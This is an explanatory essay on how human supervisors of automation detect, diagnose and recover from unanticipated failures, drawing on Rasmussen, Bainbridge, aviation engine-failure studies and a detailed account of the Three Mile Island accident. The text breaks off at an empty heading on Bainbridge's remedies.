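# Operator understanding and unanticipated automation failures

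## What people who supervise automation are asked to do

In supervisory control, a machine performs a task while a person sets its goals, watches it and takes over when needed. Airline pilots do this for most of a flight, as do control room operators at power stations and chemical plants. Their machines rarely fail, and since the 1970s engineers and psychologists have studied whether a person who does not understand a machine can catch a failure nobody foresaw after the machine has been right thousands of times. The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant faced a version of this problem in 1979, as did the crew of Air France 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. The problem has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), because some people who oversee AI systems could not do the systems' work themselves.

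### The supervisor's job

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, traced the term "supervisory control" to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn these into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results. In their strict definition, the computer closes a control loop by measuring the process through its own sensors and acting on it directly, while the person only sets the starting conditions and makes occasional adjustments. A looser definition also includes computers that only process data for display or translate a person's command into detailed steps. The person may be unable to tell the two apart, since in both cases he or she sees and acts only through the computer.

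The supervisor works in a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience in order to plan better. The person's share of this work varies between systems. In the nuclear plants of the early 1980s, the computer triggered the emergency safeguards in extreme cases, while the operators took the follow-up actions and managed less threatening failures by themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy nevertheless regarded the person in all such jobs as the backup for situations that the automatic system cannot handle.

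A person acting as a backup for automation has to notice that something is wrong (detection), find out what it is (diagnosis), and put it right (recovery). Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, described the purpose of monitoring as "detecting, diagnosing, and compensating for system failures", and most later research uses roughly the same division.

Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case of supervisory control is an elevator attendant who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button to stop the doors from closing. Suppose the doors normally reopen by themselves when something interrupts a light beam across the opening. A dog walks in ahead of its owner, the leash is too thin to interrupt the beam, and the doors shut with the dog inside and the owner outside. Detection means noticing, without an alarm, a thin strap between two doors that look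 properly closed. Diagnosis means realizing that the sensor has not registered the leash, so the doors will not reopen by themselves. Recovery means pressing the button or the emergency stop before the car moves.

A person can fail at any of these steps, and the best count of where people do fail comes from aviation. AIA/AECMA's *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response* (1998), a joint study by the American and European aerospace industry associations, examined accidents and serious incidents in which a single engine malfunctioned, the aircraft could have kept flying safely, and the crew responded wrongly. It identified 218 errors in 79 such events on jet airliners between 1959 and 1996. Only 8 percent were errors of detection, while 37 percent were errors of interpretation, which corresponds to diagnosis. The rest were errors of recovery, with 22 percent in choosing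 what to do and 33 percent in doing it.

Those percentages may overstate interpretation and execution errors, because the analysts divided these categories into more subtypes than the others and so had more chances to count an error in them. Counting events avoids part of this problem and gives the same ranking, with interpretation errors in 58 of the 79 events and detection errors in 18. The sample also contains only mishandled failures, so it shows the kinds of errors crews make but not how often they make them. AIA/AECMA stressed that crews recognize and handle the vast majority of engine malfunctions correctly. Failing jet engines also tend to be loud, so detection is presumably a larger share of the problem for machines that fail quietly, as with the leash.

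### Failures with a procedure and failures without one

If the building's instructions say what to do about a trapped leash, the attendant has only to recognize the situation and follow them. If they do not, the attendant has to work out an answer on the spot. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, made this distinction central to the design of control rooms. They sorted events into three classes:

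- Familiar events happen often, and operators have the skill to deal with them.
- Unfamiliar but anticipated events happen rarely, but the designers have foreseen them and supplied a procedure, an automatic response or some other aid.
- Unfamiliar and unanticipated events are new to the operators and the designers alike, so the operators must improvise.

An unanticipated failure is one that neither the designers' procedures nor the operators' training covered. Designers cannot eliminate these failures by trying harder, because they plan around a set of representative scenarios that they judge likely or severe enough to matter, and no such set is exhaustive. Vicente and Rasmussen pointed out that listing events and working out what information operators would need for each one has the same limitation, because the list omits any event that nobody thought of.

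They went further and called unanticipated events the major cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. Part of the support came from Rasmussen's laboratory in Denmark, which reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents. It concluded that the errors which caused accidents arose in unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have. This is suggestive, but people judge what designers could have anticipated after the fact, and the engine study complicates the conclusion. Engine failure is about as well anticipated as any event in aviation. Designers provide for it, regulators require aircraft to survive it, and pilots practice for it, yet crews still crashed.

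In 63 percent of the jet events, the first symptom was a compressor surge, a breakdown of the airflow inside the engine. At high power, a surge can sound like a shotgun fired ten feet away. Pilots had trained for a clean loss of thrust. Many simulators lacked the noise and vibration of a real surge, and no regulation required airlines to teach pilots to recognize one. In 22 events the crew reacted to one or two striking cues, such as a bang, without considering them alongside the rest of the evidence, and in seven cases this led them to act on the wrong engine. A failure described in the manual can therefore still be new to the operator, so whether a failure is unanticipated depends partly on the designers' documents and partly on the operator's own experience.

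### Knowing that a system works and knowing why

An elevator attendant who has watched the doors reverse for ten thousand passengers knows that they are reliable. One who knows that the doors reverse when something interrupts a beam of light can also predict that they will close on anything too thin to interrupt it. A person can know a machine's track record without knowing how it works, and vice versa. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* lists reliability and understandability as separate ingredients of trust in a machine.

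The second kind of knowledge is usually called a mental model, a person's working picture of how a system behaves and why. Rouse and Morris define it by what it lets a person do, which is to describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it functions and what state it is in, and predict what it will do next. They conceded that this definition is close to a synonym for knowledge in general, and doubted how much the concept adds. It is still useful here because it identifies the knowledge that would help with a failure nobody has documented.

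A mental model may be incomplete or even incorrect. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that designers' models may fail to match the systems they designed. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-Based Models in Supervisory Control*, distinguished how definite a person's beliefs are from how well they agree with the facts, since people can act with complete certainty and be wrong. He also pointed out that under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever happens. This is because the revised probability is proportional to the starting probability times the likelihood of the evidence. An operator who reasoned by that rule and regarded some failure as impossible could watch it unfold and never conclude that it was happening.

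One way to test an operator's mental model is to ask how likely the system is to respond in each possible way to each action the operator might take, then compare the answers with what happens. Sheridan and Hennessy recommended this, noting that the US Weather Service had scored its forecasters in a similar way for some 15 years. There is less agreement about what a good model should contain. After a field study with eight petrochemical plant operators, ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* widened the definition from how a system works to include how it fails and what workarounds exist. The sample is small, but the addition seems right for someone whose job is to back up the automation.

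In all these cases, at least somebody could work out what the machine should do. We could no longer assume this with superhuman AI, meaning an AI system that outperforms the best people at the task they are overseeing, as chess programs have outplayed world champions for decades. A supervisor who disagrees with such a system is more likely to be wrong than the system is, so the supervisor cannot treat disagreement as a sign of failure.

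Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described an early form of this difficulty in industrial control. A computer can apply fully specified rules faster than a person and take more variables into account. The person therefore cannot check in real time that it is following the rules, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. She asked whose decision should count when the two disagree, if the computer was installed because human judgment was inadequate, and she called the monitor's task impossible. Unlike most current AI, the computers she described followed rules that people had written.

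### How many failures one operator meets

Operators may not acquire the understanding they need simply by doing the job, because they may rarely see a failure. If a system fails once in 10,000 operations and an operator supervises 500 operations a year, the expected number of failures is 500/10,000, or 0.05 a year. That is one failure every 20 years, or two in a 40-year career. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the number an operator meets follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of meeting none in a career is e⁻², or about 14 percent. The table repeats the calculation for a system that fails ten times as often and one that fails a tenth as often.

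| Failure rate | Average wait for one failure | Expected failures in 40 years | Chance of meeting none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 years | 20 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 years | 2 | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200 years | 0.2 | 82% |

The two failures in the middle row may well be of different kinds. If the system can fail in ten equally likely ways, an operator will meet any particular one an average of 0.2 times in a career, and has an 82 percent chance of never meeting it. Operators therefore learn on the job to trust the system, but learn almost nothing about how it fails. Even ten years without a failure, or 5,000 operations, is weak grounds for that trust. A system that failed once in 1,700 operations would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing the same record, so the operator cannot confidently tell it from one that is six times as reliable. The likely result,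 which Sheridan and Hennessy listed among the ways supervisors fail, is that operators step in too seldom because the system has always done well in the past.

These inputs are invented, but aviation has a close parallel. Aviation Week's *When Your Only Engine Fails* says many pilots will fly long careers without a serious engine abnormality. The AIA/AECMA study found that engines had become far more reliable over about 20 years, while the rate of accidents per departure from mishandled malfunctions had stayed about the same, so crews were mishandling a larger share of malfunctions. The study linked this partly to the growing number of crews with little or no experience of a real engine failure. Lack of practice is probably not the whole explanation. The remaining failures may also have been harder to recognize, as the FAA, the US aviation regulator, has listed changes in the symptoms of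 engine failure as one cause of pilots' difficulties, alongside improved reliability, changes in crews' experience and poor training.

### Three answers

Bainbridge argued that operators can devise a successful new strategy for an unusual situation only if they know the process well enough, and that this knowledge develops through use, but automation takes away the chance to use it. If she is right, operators who know how a system works should do better than others on faults nobody has prepared them for, even if they do no better on faults they have practiced.

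Others would put the effort into procedures, displays and training. If each operator meets a given failure twice in a career, an organization with 1,000 operators meets it 50 times a year, and it can write down what it learns and rehearse it in simulators. AIA/AECMA mostly recommended measures of this kind: more realistic simulators, training in recognizing malfunctions, and a review of engine displays. Bainbridge objected that procedures cannot cover every possibility and that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Pooled experience is also limited, since a fault that occurs once in ten million operations would reach even this organization only once in 20 years. Vicente and Rasmussen's answer was to design displays that show the relationships that hold when a plant is working properly, so operators can see when one breaks, whatever the cause. It is debatable whether such a display replaces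 operators' understanding or supplies it.

Another response is to accept that supervisors will miss the rare failure and argue that overall reliability matters more. Suppose people doing the task by hand make a serious error once in 1,000 operations. Over the 20,000 operations of a career, that is 20 errors, against two for the machine even if its supervisor never catches anything. On these numbers, the machine is the worse choice only if its average failure does more than ten times the harm of a human error. That could happen if, for instance, one hidden fault affects every copy of a system at once. Judging whether it does happen requires comparing the total harm with and without the machine, which can't be worked out from a count of the failures that supervisors missed.

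## Three Mile Island, 1979: how the operators misread a stuck-open valve

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and nobody closed off the leak for more than two hours. The emergency cooling pumps started automatically, as designed, but the operators believed that the system already held too much water. They turned the pumps down, and the core overheated. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) concluded that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, and that poor training, confusing procedures and failed equipment had contributed to those actions.

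### The parts of the plant that mattered

In this type of reactor, pumps drive water, called the reactor coolant, around a closed loop and through the hot core. High pressure, normally about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi) at Three Mile Island, keeps the coolant liquid far above its usual boiling point. In the steam generators, the coolant heats a separate supply of water, the feedwater, which boils and drives the turbine. If the feedwater stops, the coolant loses its main way of getting rid of heat. Heat must still be removed after the nuclear reaction shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing it, at first about 6 percent as much as when the reactor was running.

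The pressurizer is a tank connected to the loop, with water in its lower part and a cushion of steam above. A relief valve at the top opens when the pressure gets too high and lets steam out through a drain pipe to another tank. If the relief valve fails to close, the operators can stop the flow by shutting a backup called the block valve. If the loop loses pressure, high-pressure injection starts automatically. At Three Mile Island, this meant two large pumps forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the loop.

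No instrument measured how much water covered the core. The operators judged this from the water level in the pressurizer, which is a good guide as long as the rest of the loop is full of liquid.

### From the pump trip to the block valve

At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., with the plant at 97 percent power, the feedwater pumps began to shut down. The likely cause was water that had leaked into the compressed-air system controlling some valves, a fault that had occurred at least twice before. The turbine stopped two seconds later. The coolant heated up and expanded, the pressure rose to 2,255 psi, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the pumps began to shut down, the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear reaction. The pressure then fell, reaching 2,205 psi at 13 seconds. The relief valve should have closed at that pressure, but it stayed open.

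Three emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, and an operator noticed that they were running. He did not notice two lights showing that a valve on each of the two emergency lines was closed, which kept water from reaching the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes, and eight minutes passed before Craig Faust, one of the two operators in the control room, found the closed valves and opened them. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it gave the crew a second problem to solve while the first got worse.

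High-pressure injection started two minutes into the accident. About two and a half minutes later the other operator, Edward Frederick, shut off one pump and reduced the second to less than 100 gallons a minute. A minute after that, the coolant began to boil. The crew, still worried about having too much water, also drained some through the let-down line, the loop's ordinary outlet. Within 100 minutes the system had lost some 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity, through the valve and the let-down line.

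Shortly after 5:00, the four pumps that circulated the coolant began to shake violently. The crew followed their training and stopped two of them at 5:14, then the other two at 5:41, which ended the forced flow of water through the core. By about 6:00, at least a few fuel rods had burst. Around then, several managers discussed the plant by telephone with Leland Rogers, the site representative of Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor. Rogers asked whether the block valve was shut. Someone went to check, and Rogers was told that it was.

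The operators closed the block valve at 6:22, 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. It is unclear whose idea this was. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it, but he also testified that he and his colleagues did it because they could think of nothing else to try.

Closing the valve stopped the leak but did not replace the lost water. The crew did not restore full water injection for almost another hour, and then ran it for only 18 minutes. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the metal casing had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods, and that the accident would cost at least $1 billion. Only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine reached the environment, while the reactor's coolant loop alone retained 7.5 million.

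### Why the crew cut back the water

Frederick told the investigators that the rapidly rising pressurizer level had made him think the injection was excessive and the system would soon "go solid", meaning that it would fill completely with water, including the pressurizer. Water hardly compresses, so pressure is difficult to control without a cushion of steam. The operators' instructors had taught them that going solid could damage the plant and that they should prevent it. Given this training and the level reading, turning down the pumps was the correct response.

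The rule depends on level and pressure moving together, as they usually do. When the coolant expands or the operators add water, the level rises and compresses the steam, which raises the pressure. When water leaks from a pipe, both fall. But when a leak at the top of the pressurizer lets out steam, the pressure falls while water can flow up from the loop to replace the steam, raising the level.

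Boiling makes the two readings diverge further. Water's boiling point falls with its pressure, so hot coolant at a constant temperature starts to boil once the pressure drops far enough, a point engineers call saturation. At 1,000 psi, steam takes up about 20 times as much space as the same weight of water. Bubbles forming in the core and the pipes push liquid out of the loop and into the pressurizer.

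The water level in the pressurizer can rise even as the system loses water. The water in the pressurizer equals all the water in the system minus the water in the rest of the loop. While the rest of the loop is full of liquid, the amount of water there barely changes, so the pressurizer level tracks the total. But suppose a leak removes 100 cubic feet of water from the system while steam bubbles push 150 cubic feet out of the rest of the loop. The pressurizer then contains 50 cubic feet more than before, although the system has lost 100. An operator who reads the level in the usual way will conclude that there is too much water, and more boiling in the core will reinforce the mistake by raising the level further.

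The water level in the pressurizer began to rise again 48 seconds into the accident, because the crew were adding water faster than it was escaping through the stuck-open valve. The level rose further when the steam generators boiled dry and the coolant heated up and expanded. Frederick mistakenly cut the injection at about four and a half minutes, about a minute before the coolant reached saturation and began to boil. Cutting the injection probably hastened the boiling, which then kept the level high, so the crew helped produce the high reading that seemed to justify cutting it.

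The operators could have avoided the damage without knowing where the leak was. The Kemeny Commission concluded that full injection of cooling water would have protected the core even with the relief valve stuck open. The operators were there to back up the automatic equipment, but they would have done better to leave it alone.

### What the other instruments showed

The pressurizer level was one reading among many, and most of the others pointed toward a leak, boiling or both.

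| Indicator | What it showed | What the crew took it to mean | What it meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve light | The power that opened the valve was off | The valve had closed | The control system had sent the command to close; the valve was still open |
| Pressurizer level | Rising, eventually to the top of the scale | The system was nearly full | Water was moving into the pressurizer while the system as a whole ran short |
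| Coolant pressure and temperature | Pressure falling; temperature constant after injection began | An unfamiliar situation, with plenty of water in the system | The system was losing coolant, and what remained was starting to boil |
| Drain-pipe temperature | About 230°F as the shift supervisor recalled it; up to 285°F in the records | Leftover heat from the valve's brief opening, in a pipe that always ran hot | The valve was still letting out steam and hot water |
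| Containment sump alarm, 4:11 | High water, later more than 6 feet | Water of unknown origin | Coolant had filled the drain tank and overflowed |
| Neutron count, 4:20 | Higher than normal | Nothing they recognized | Steam bubbles were displacing water in the core |
| Coolant pumps, shortly after 5:00 | Violent vibration | A danger to the pumps and pipes | The pumps were moving steam along with the water |

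The relief valve had also stuck open about a year earlier, and the plant had responded by installing the indicator light. The light was wired to the command rather than to the valve, so after a command to close, it would indicate that the valve was closed whether or not it had actually closed.

The operators should have been able to tell from the drain pipe's temperature that the relief valve was open. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign of an open relief valve, and another called for closing the block valve at 130°F. But the relief valve or one nearby had been leaking slightly, and the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks without anyone closing the block valve. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, testified that he had seen 198°F in the logs and could remember readings just over 200°F. Nobody had given the operators adequate information about how hot the pipe should get after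 the valve opened. A reading of 230°F was therefore easy to explain away in the first few minutes. It became harder to explain as the pipe failed to cool, but the crew would have had to keep checking the temperature to notice that.

Over 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. One supervisor said that at least 52 alarms were always lit in the control room, even in normal operation. Faust later said the alarm panel "wasn't giving us any useful information." The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and jammed at one point. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel.

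Detection took seconds, diagnosis took two hours, and recovery meant closing one valve. The crew had a separate explanation for most of the readings, and several of these explanations were reasonable on their own, but the readings were much stronger evidence when considered together. If each of four independent readings is three times as likely when the valve is open as when it is closed, together they multiply the odds that it is open by 3⁴, or 81. The real readings were not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a person who explains away each reading as it arrives still misses their combined effect.

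### What the operators had learned

The operators were careful and qualified by the standards of their industry. The Kemeny Commission found that the plant's training met the requirements of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Candidates from Three Mile Island scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing examinations and operating tests. The problem was gaps in the standard. A candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still qualify with a passing average. The plant's program put little emphasis on understanding the fundamentals of the reactor, and its instructors had no more formal education than their students.

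Operators practiced emergencies on a simulator at Babcock & Wilcox that could not produce a rising pressurizer level together with falling pressure, the combination the crew faced on March 28. The simulator sessions also did not prepare operators for an accident with several simultaneous failures. The company's trainers had little contact with the engineers who designed its plants and decided the course content themselves.

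Simulator training can give operators a false model of a plant, not just an incomplete one. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, which draws on the Kemeny report and the NRC inquiry led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, the operators' simulator always moved level and pressure in the same direction, and it stopped if a trainee let the system fill completely with water. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Mike Derivan, a former shift supervisor at another Babcock & Wilcox plant, recalled that the company would also fail a candidate who broke the rules for controlling injection. Practice would have strengthened the habit of watching the level and protecting the steam cushion. In Rasmussen's terms this was rule-based behavior, and it had worked in every case the operators had met.

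The operators knew in general terms what saturation was, but no one had trained them specifically in the danger of coolant boiling in the core, even though the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, believed that saturation had occurred there in an incident the year before. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and recognized that the situation was abnormal, but he could not say what caused it either. He told the investigators he had never seen the pressurizer level go so high while the pressure was low.

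### Davis-Besse, eighteen months earlier

Other operators had already seen that combination. On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, lost feedwater and its relief valve stuck open. A relay was missing from the valve's control circuit. Coolant pressure fell from 2,255 psi to 875 psi in about 21 minutes while the pressurizer level rose, and the crew turned off high-pressure injection. According to Derivan, the shift supervisor, all five licensed operators involved agreed with the decision, for the same reason that the crew at Three Mile Island would later have. After about 20 minutes he realized what was happening, and the crew closed the block valve. The plant suffered no serious consequences.

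The most obvious difference is that the Davis-Besse crew worked out the cause in 20 minutes. Derivan had much the same training as the Three Mile Island operators, so that training did not make the diagnosis impossible. It is hard to know how much of the difference came from better understanding, because some of it could be luck and there is no second Davis-Besse crew for comparison.

The Davis-Besse reactor was also at only 9 percent power, while Three Mile Island had been at 97 percent. The heat that remains after a shutdown depends mainly on the reactor's earlier power level, so the Davis-Besse crew had very roughly a tenth as much heat to remove and more time to correct a mistake. More than a year before the 1979 accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that the same event at full power would quite possibly, even probably, have uncovered the core.

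The warning did not reach Three Mile Island, although several people had tried to send it. Derivan reproduces the main points of a November 1977 exchange inside Babcock & Wilcox. An engineer named Kelly pointed out that the Davis-Besse operators had stopped injection when the level recovered, without regard to pressure, and suggested guidelines for other plants. A colleague named Walters replied that the operators had responded correctly given how the company trained them. He and the training department both assumed that pressure and level would follow the same trend in a loss of coolant, which the event at Davis-Besse had just shown to be false.

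A senior engineer at the company repeated the warning 13 months before the accident, also without success. In January 1978 an NRC official raised the possibility that operators could make this error, but the NRC did not notify the plants' owners. In April 1978 an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, sent Babcock & Wilcox his analysis of rising water level and falling pressure. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer and told none of its customers. It also did not tell them that relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants before the accident.

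Even if a warning had reached Three Mile Island, it might have been slow to reach the operators. Technical analysts without nuclear backgrounds screened reports from other plants, and the reports could then take months to reach the person in the training department who reviewed them. Operators got one two-hour class a year on what had happened at other plants.

Specialists had anticipated this general type of accident. The Reactor Safety Study, a large federal assessment completed in 1974, had found that small leaks of about this size were much more likely than the huge pipe breaks that regulators concentrated on, and could do as much harm. The Kemeny Commission noted that, based on the study's probabilities, the industry should have expected such an accident by 1979, because American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years. But the operators had not anticipated the failure, because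 their training had not covered it and their procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not explain that coolant would keep escaping until they closed the block valve.

### Was it the instruments and the organization?

One could conclude that the operators' understanding was irrelevant, because they acted on their instrument readings and did what their instructors had taught them. The remedy would then be better instruments and instructors.

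There is good evidence that the instruments contributed to the operators' mistake. At Beznau, a Swiss plant, a relief valve also stuck open, but the operators found it in about three minutes because their control room had a mechanical indicator of the valve's actual position. At Three Mile Island, the architect-engineer had never systematically tested the control room design against a serious accident. The NRC's special inquiry, led by Rogovin, included a separate human-factors study of how far control room design, training and emergency procedures had caused the operators' errors. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed eight investigative reports in *Three Mile Island* (1980) and found that most investigators blamed a combination of equipment malfunctions, inadequate training, poor design and inadequate procedures.

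Derivan makes the strongest case against blaming the operators. He counts about a dozen operators at two plants who made the same decision 18 months apart, all convinced they were right. In his view, Babcock & Wilcox trained people correctly for leaks from the water-filled part of the system but did not understand leaks from the steam space at the top of the pressurizer. He compares the operators to drivers taught to steer the wrong way in a skid by an instructor who did not know how cars behave on ice. He adds that investigators left this out deliberately, partly because a lawsuit was coming and partly because people would have asked what else the company had got wrong. That last claim is speculation, and Derivan is defending a decision he also made, but the Walters memo supports his account of what the company believed.

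If he is right, the accident was still a failure of understanding, and it began at the company that designed the reactor. More training from people who shared the false assumption would then have made things worse. This may also explain why bringing in senior staff did not help much. The Kemeny Commission found that managers and engineers at the plant also had trouble analyzing events, and that long delays followed even after they took charge.

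The valve light alone does not easily explain what happened after 6:22. By then the block valve was shut and the leak had stopped, yet nearly an hour passed before anyone restored full injection. The crew evidently still did not grasp how much water the core had lost. With a correct light, they would have closed the valve early and prevented the accident, but they would still have misunderstood what the pressurizer level meant. That misunderstanding would have remained a danger in any other leak from the top of the pressurizer.

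Davis-Besse also complicates the case for understanding. Derivan recalls that he and his crew were reluctant to restart injection even after they knew why the level had gone off the scale, because both the indicated level and their training were still reasons not to. Knowing why the reading was misleading was apparently not enough, at least for a while, to make experienced operators disregard an indicator they had practiced following for years.

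A simpler rule, to keep injection running whenever pressure is low, could also have saved the core. Operators could have followed it without understanding how a pressurizer behaves, and the industry later rewrote its emergency procedures to respond to symptoms like low pressure. A position indicator would have shown that this valve was open, the rule would have dealt with a wider class of leaks, and a sound understanding of saturation might have dealt with some faults that neither covered. The operators had none of the three, so the accident can't show how much that understanding would have added to the other two.

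## Why rare failures are the hardest for operators: Rasmussen and Bainbridge, 1979–1983

Two papers published in 1983 offered reasons why operators who run a plant competently every day can still fail when something rare goes wrong. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, argued that people tend not to reason about a problem when they have a familiar response to it. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation takes away the practice they would need to reason well. Neither paper reported a new experiment, so although both theories fit accidents like Three Mile Island, they still needed testing.

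### Rasmussen's three levels

Rasmussen divided behavior according to what controls it:

- Skill-based behavior is practiced action that runs without conscious attention, such as riding a bicycle. People usually can't explain how they do it.
- Rule-based behavior follows a stored rule of the form "if this happens, do that". People learn these rules from experience, colleagues or written procedures, and can usually state them.
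- Knowledge-based behavior begins when no stored rule fits. The person sets an explicit goal, uses a mental model to predict what different plans would do, and chooses one.

A driver may use all three levels on one trip, steering by skill, stopping at a red light by rule, and working out a way around a closed road from knowledge of the town. The level also depends on the person, since an expert may do by habit what a beginner has to plan.

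Operators keep the rules that have worked, so a rule that survives reflects something true about the system. But operators can follow the rule without knowing what that is, and it may depend on a condition that has never changed in their experience.

Each level also uses a different kind of information, which Rasmussen called signals, signs and symbols. His example was a flow meter on a pipe with a valve. When an operator is trying to hold the flow at a target, the needle is a signal. It shows only how far the flow is from the target, and the operator adjusts the valve to bring it back.

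An operator reads a flow meter's needle as a sign when using it to choose a rule. If the valve is open and the needle is off target, the rule is to adjust the flow. If the valve is closed but the needle still shows flow, the rule is to recalibrate the meter.

Suppose the operator recalibrates the meter and it still shows flow through the closed valve. The operator has no further rule to follow, but can treat the needle as a symbol that stands for liquid moving through the pipe, and reason about where the liquid could be going, perhaps through a leak. The needle may be in the same position as before, but the operator now treats it as evidence about the plant instead of a reason to recalibrate. A sign can only call up a rule the operator already has, so it can't help the operator make a new rule or predict how the plant will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance.

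Rasmussen also studied recordings of people talking through their work on computers and process plants, and found that they moved between several descriptions of the same system, from its purpose down to its physical parts. The valve's purpose explains why there should be no flow when it is closed, and its physical condition, such as dirt in the seal, explains why there is some. The rule about recalibrating the meter includes neither explanation.

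### How a familiar cue ends the search

Part of a new fault usually resembles something the operator has seen before. The operator therefore recognizes that part, applies the rule that goes with it, and never starts the reasoning that could reveal the fault. *Notes on human performance analysis* (Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen, 1981) calls this a "familiar association short cut".

Their report contains a chart for classifying operators' errors through a series of questions. The analyst first asks whether the situation was routine and, if not, whether the operator responded to the change. If a known procedure covered the situation, the analyst asks whether the operator realized this. If the situation was unique and called for reasoning, the analyst asks whether the operator realized that. An operator who didn't realize it and responded to a familiar cue that was only part of the available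 information took the short cut. An operator who started to reason could still fail by overlooking information, assuming it without checking, misinterpreting it or ignoring side effects.

In Rasmussen's terms, the crew at Three Mile Island read the rising pressurizer level as a sign of too much water and applied the rule for that condition. An operator who read it as a symbol would have asked how the level could rise while the pressure fell. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told Congress that the crew had been trying to work out which procedure to follow, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

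A pipeline rupture near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010 followed the same pattern. In the review *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch (2017), a retired US transport accident investigator, reports that alarms sounded almost immediately in the control center in Edmonton, Canada. The operators mistook the rupture for a gap in the flow, a harmless condition that can form where a pipeline crosses hills and that operators correct by raising the pressure. They ran the pumps twice, for almost an hour and a half in total, which forced more oil out through the break. The misdiagnosis lasted more than 17 hours, even though the operators called in supervisors to help. More than 800,000 gallons of oil spilled, and the cleanup cost over $1 billion.

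Operators take the short cut of applying a familiar rule because it usually works. Suppose a pattern of alarms has its usual cause 999 times in 1,000. An operator who always applies the rule will respond quickly and correctly 999 times. Stopping to reason every time would slow those 999 responses and help only once. Reasoning is also hard. Rasmussen thought that people can attend to only a few parts of a problem at once, prefer a chain of simple steps, and rarely go back to try a different line of thought.

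The evidence for the short cut was fairly weak in 1983. Hollnagel and colleagues based their common categories on a preliminary analysis of 200 reports of events at US nuclear plants. They considered such reports not detailed enough for complicated cases, so they normally classified only the first error in a chain. An analyst who already knows the cause can also easily see which cue the operator should have distrusted. Rasmussen wrote that it was very difficult to study by experiment how practiced routines interfere with reasoning. The scheme is still used to sort failures, and *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) uses it to divide failures involving automation into four classes. Its continued use doesn't establish whether operators who understand a system are better at avoiding the short cut.

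### Bainbridge's argument

Strauch presents Bainbridge's paper as an extension of Rasmussen's work, but Bainbridge has rejected this account. She had studied people controlling the power supply to steel furnaces, where conditions kept changing. In her view, Rasmussen's models suited technicians looking for a fault in a machine whose state stays the same, but left out how operators build a picture of a changing process and anticipate what it will do. Her own argument depends on operators having that picture.

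Bainbridge starts with the designer, who regards operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little support. They also have to cope with the designer's mistakes, which she considered a major source of trouble, although she conceded that the figures were difficult to interpret and that people were reluctant to publish them.

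Operators need practice to do the work that automation leaves them. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Without practice, the experienced operator gradually becomes more like the beginner. If the process starts to swing after such an operator takes over, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the operator has misjudged the controls. Diagnostic skill fades too, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. People normally take over when something has already gone wrong and they need more skill than usual, but lack of practice is likely to have left them with less.

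Even a well-practiced operator needs time to learn what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the current state of the process. Someone who has been watching an automatic system and must suddenly take over does not have that time, and has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge claimed that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. She based this on laboratory studies of vigilance, beginning with Mackworth's in 1950. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

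These problems may have been hard to see in early automated plants because the supervisors had often controlled the same process by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills". The next generation of operators would not have that practice. If this is right, an automated plant could run safely for years and become harder to rescue as its first operators retired, even if the equipment stayed the same.

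Bainbridge's last premise is that when a computer makes decisions faster than its human supervisor can, the supervisor can judge only whether those decisions seem acceptable. Drills and alarms could not solve this problem, because even a fully alert operator who had practiced that morning would face it.

### Her remedies

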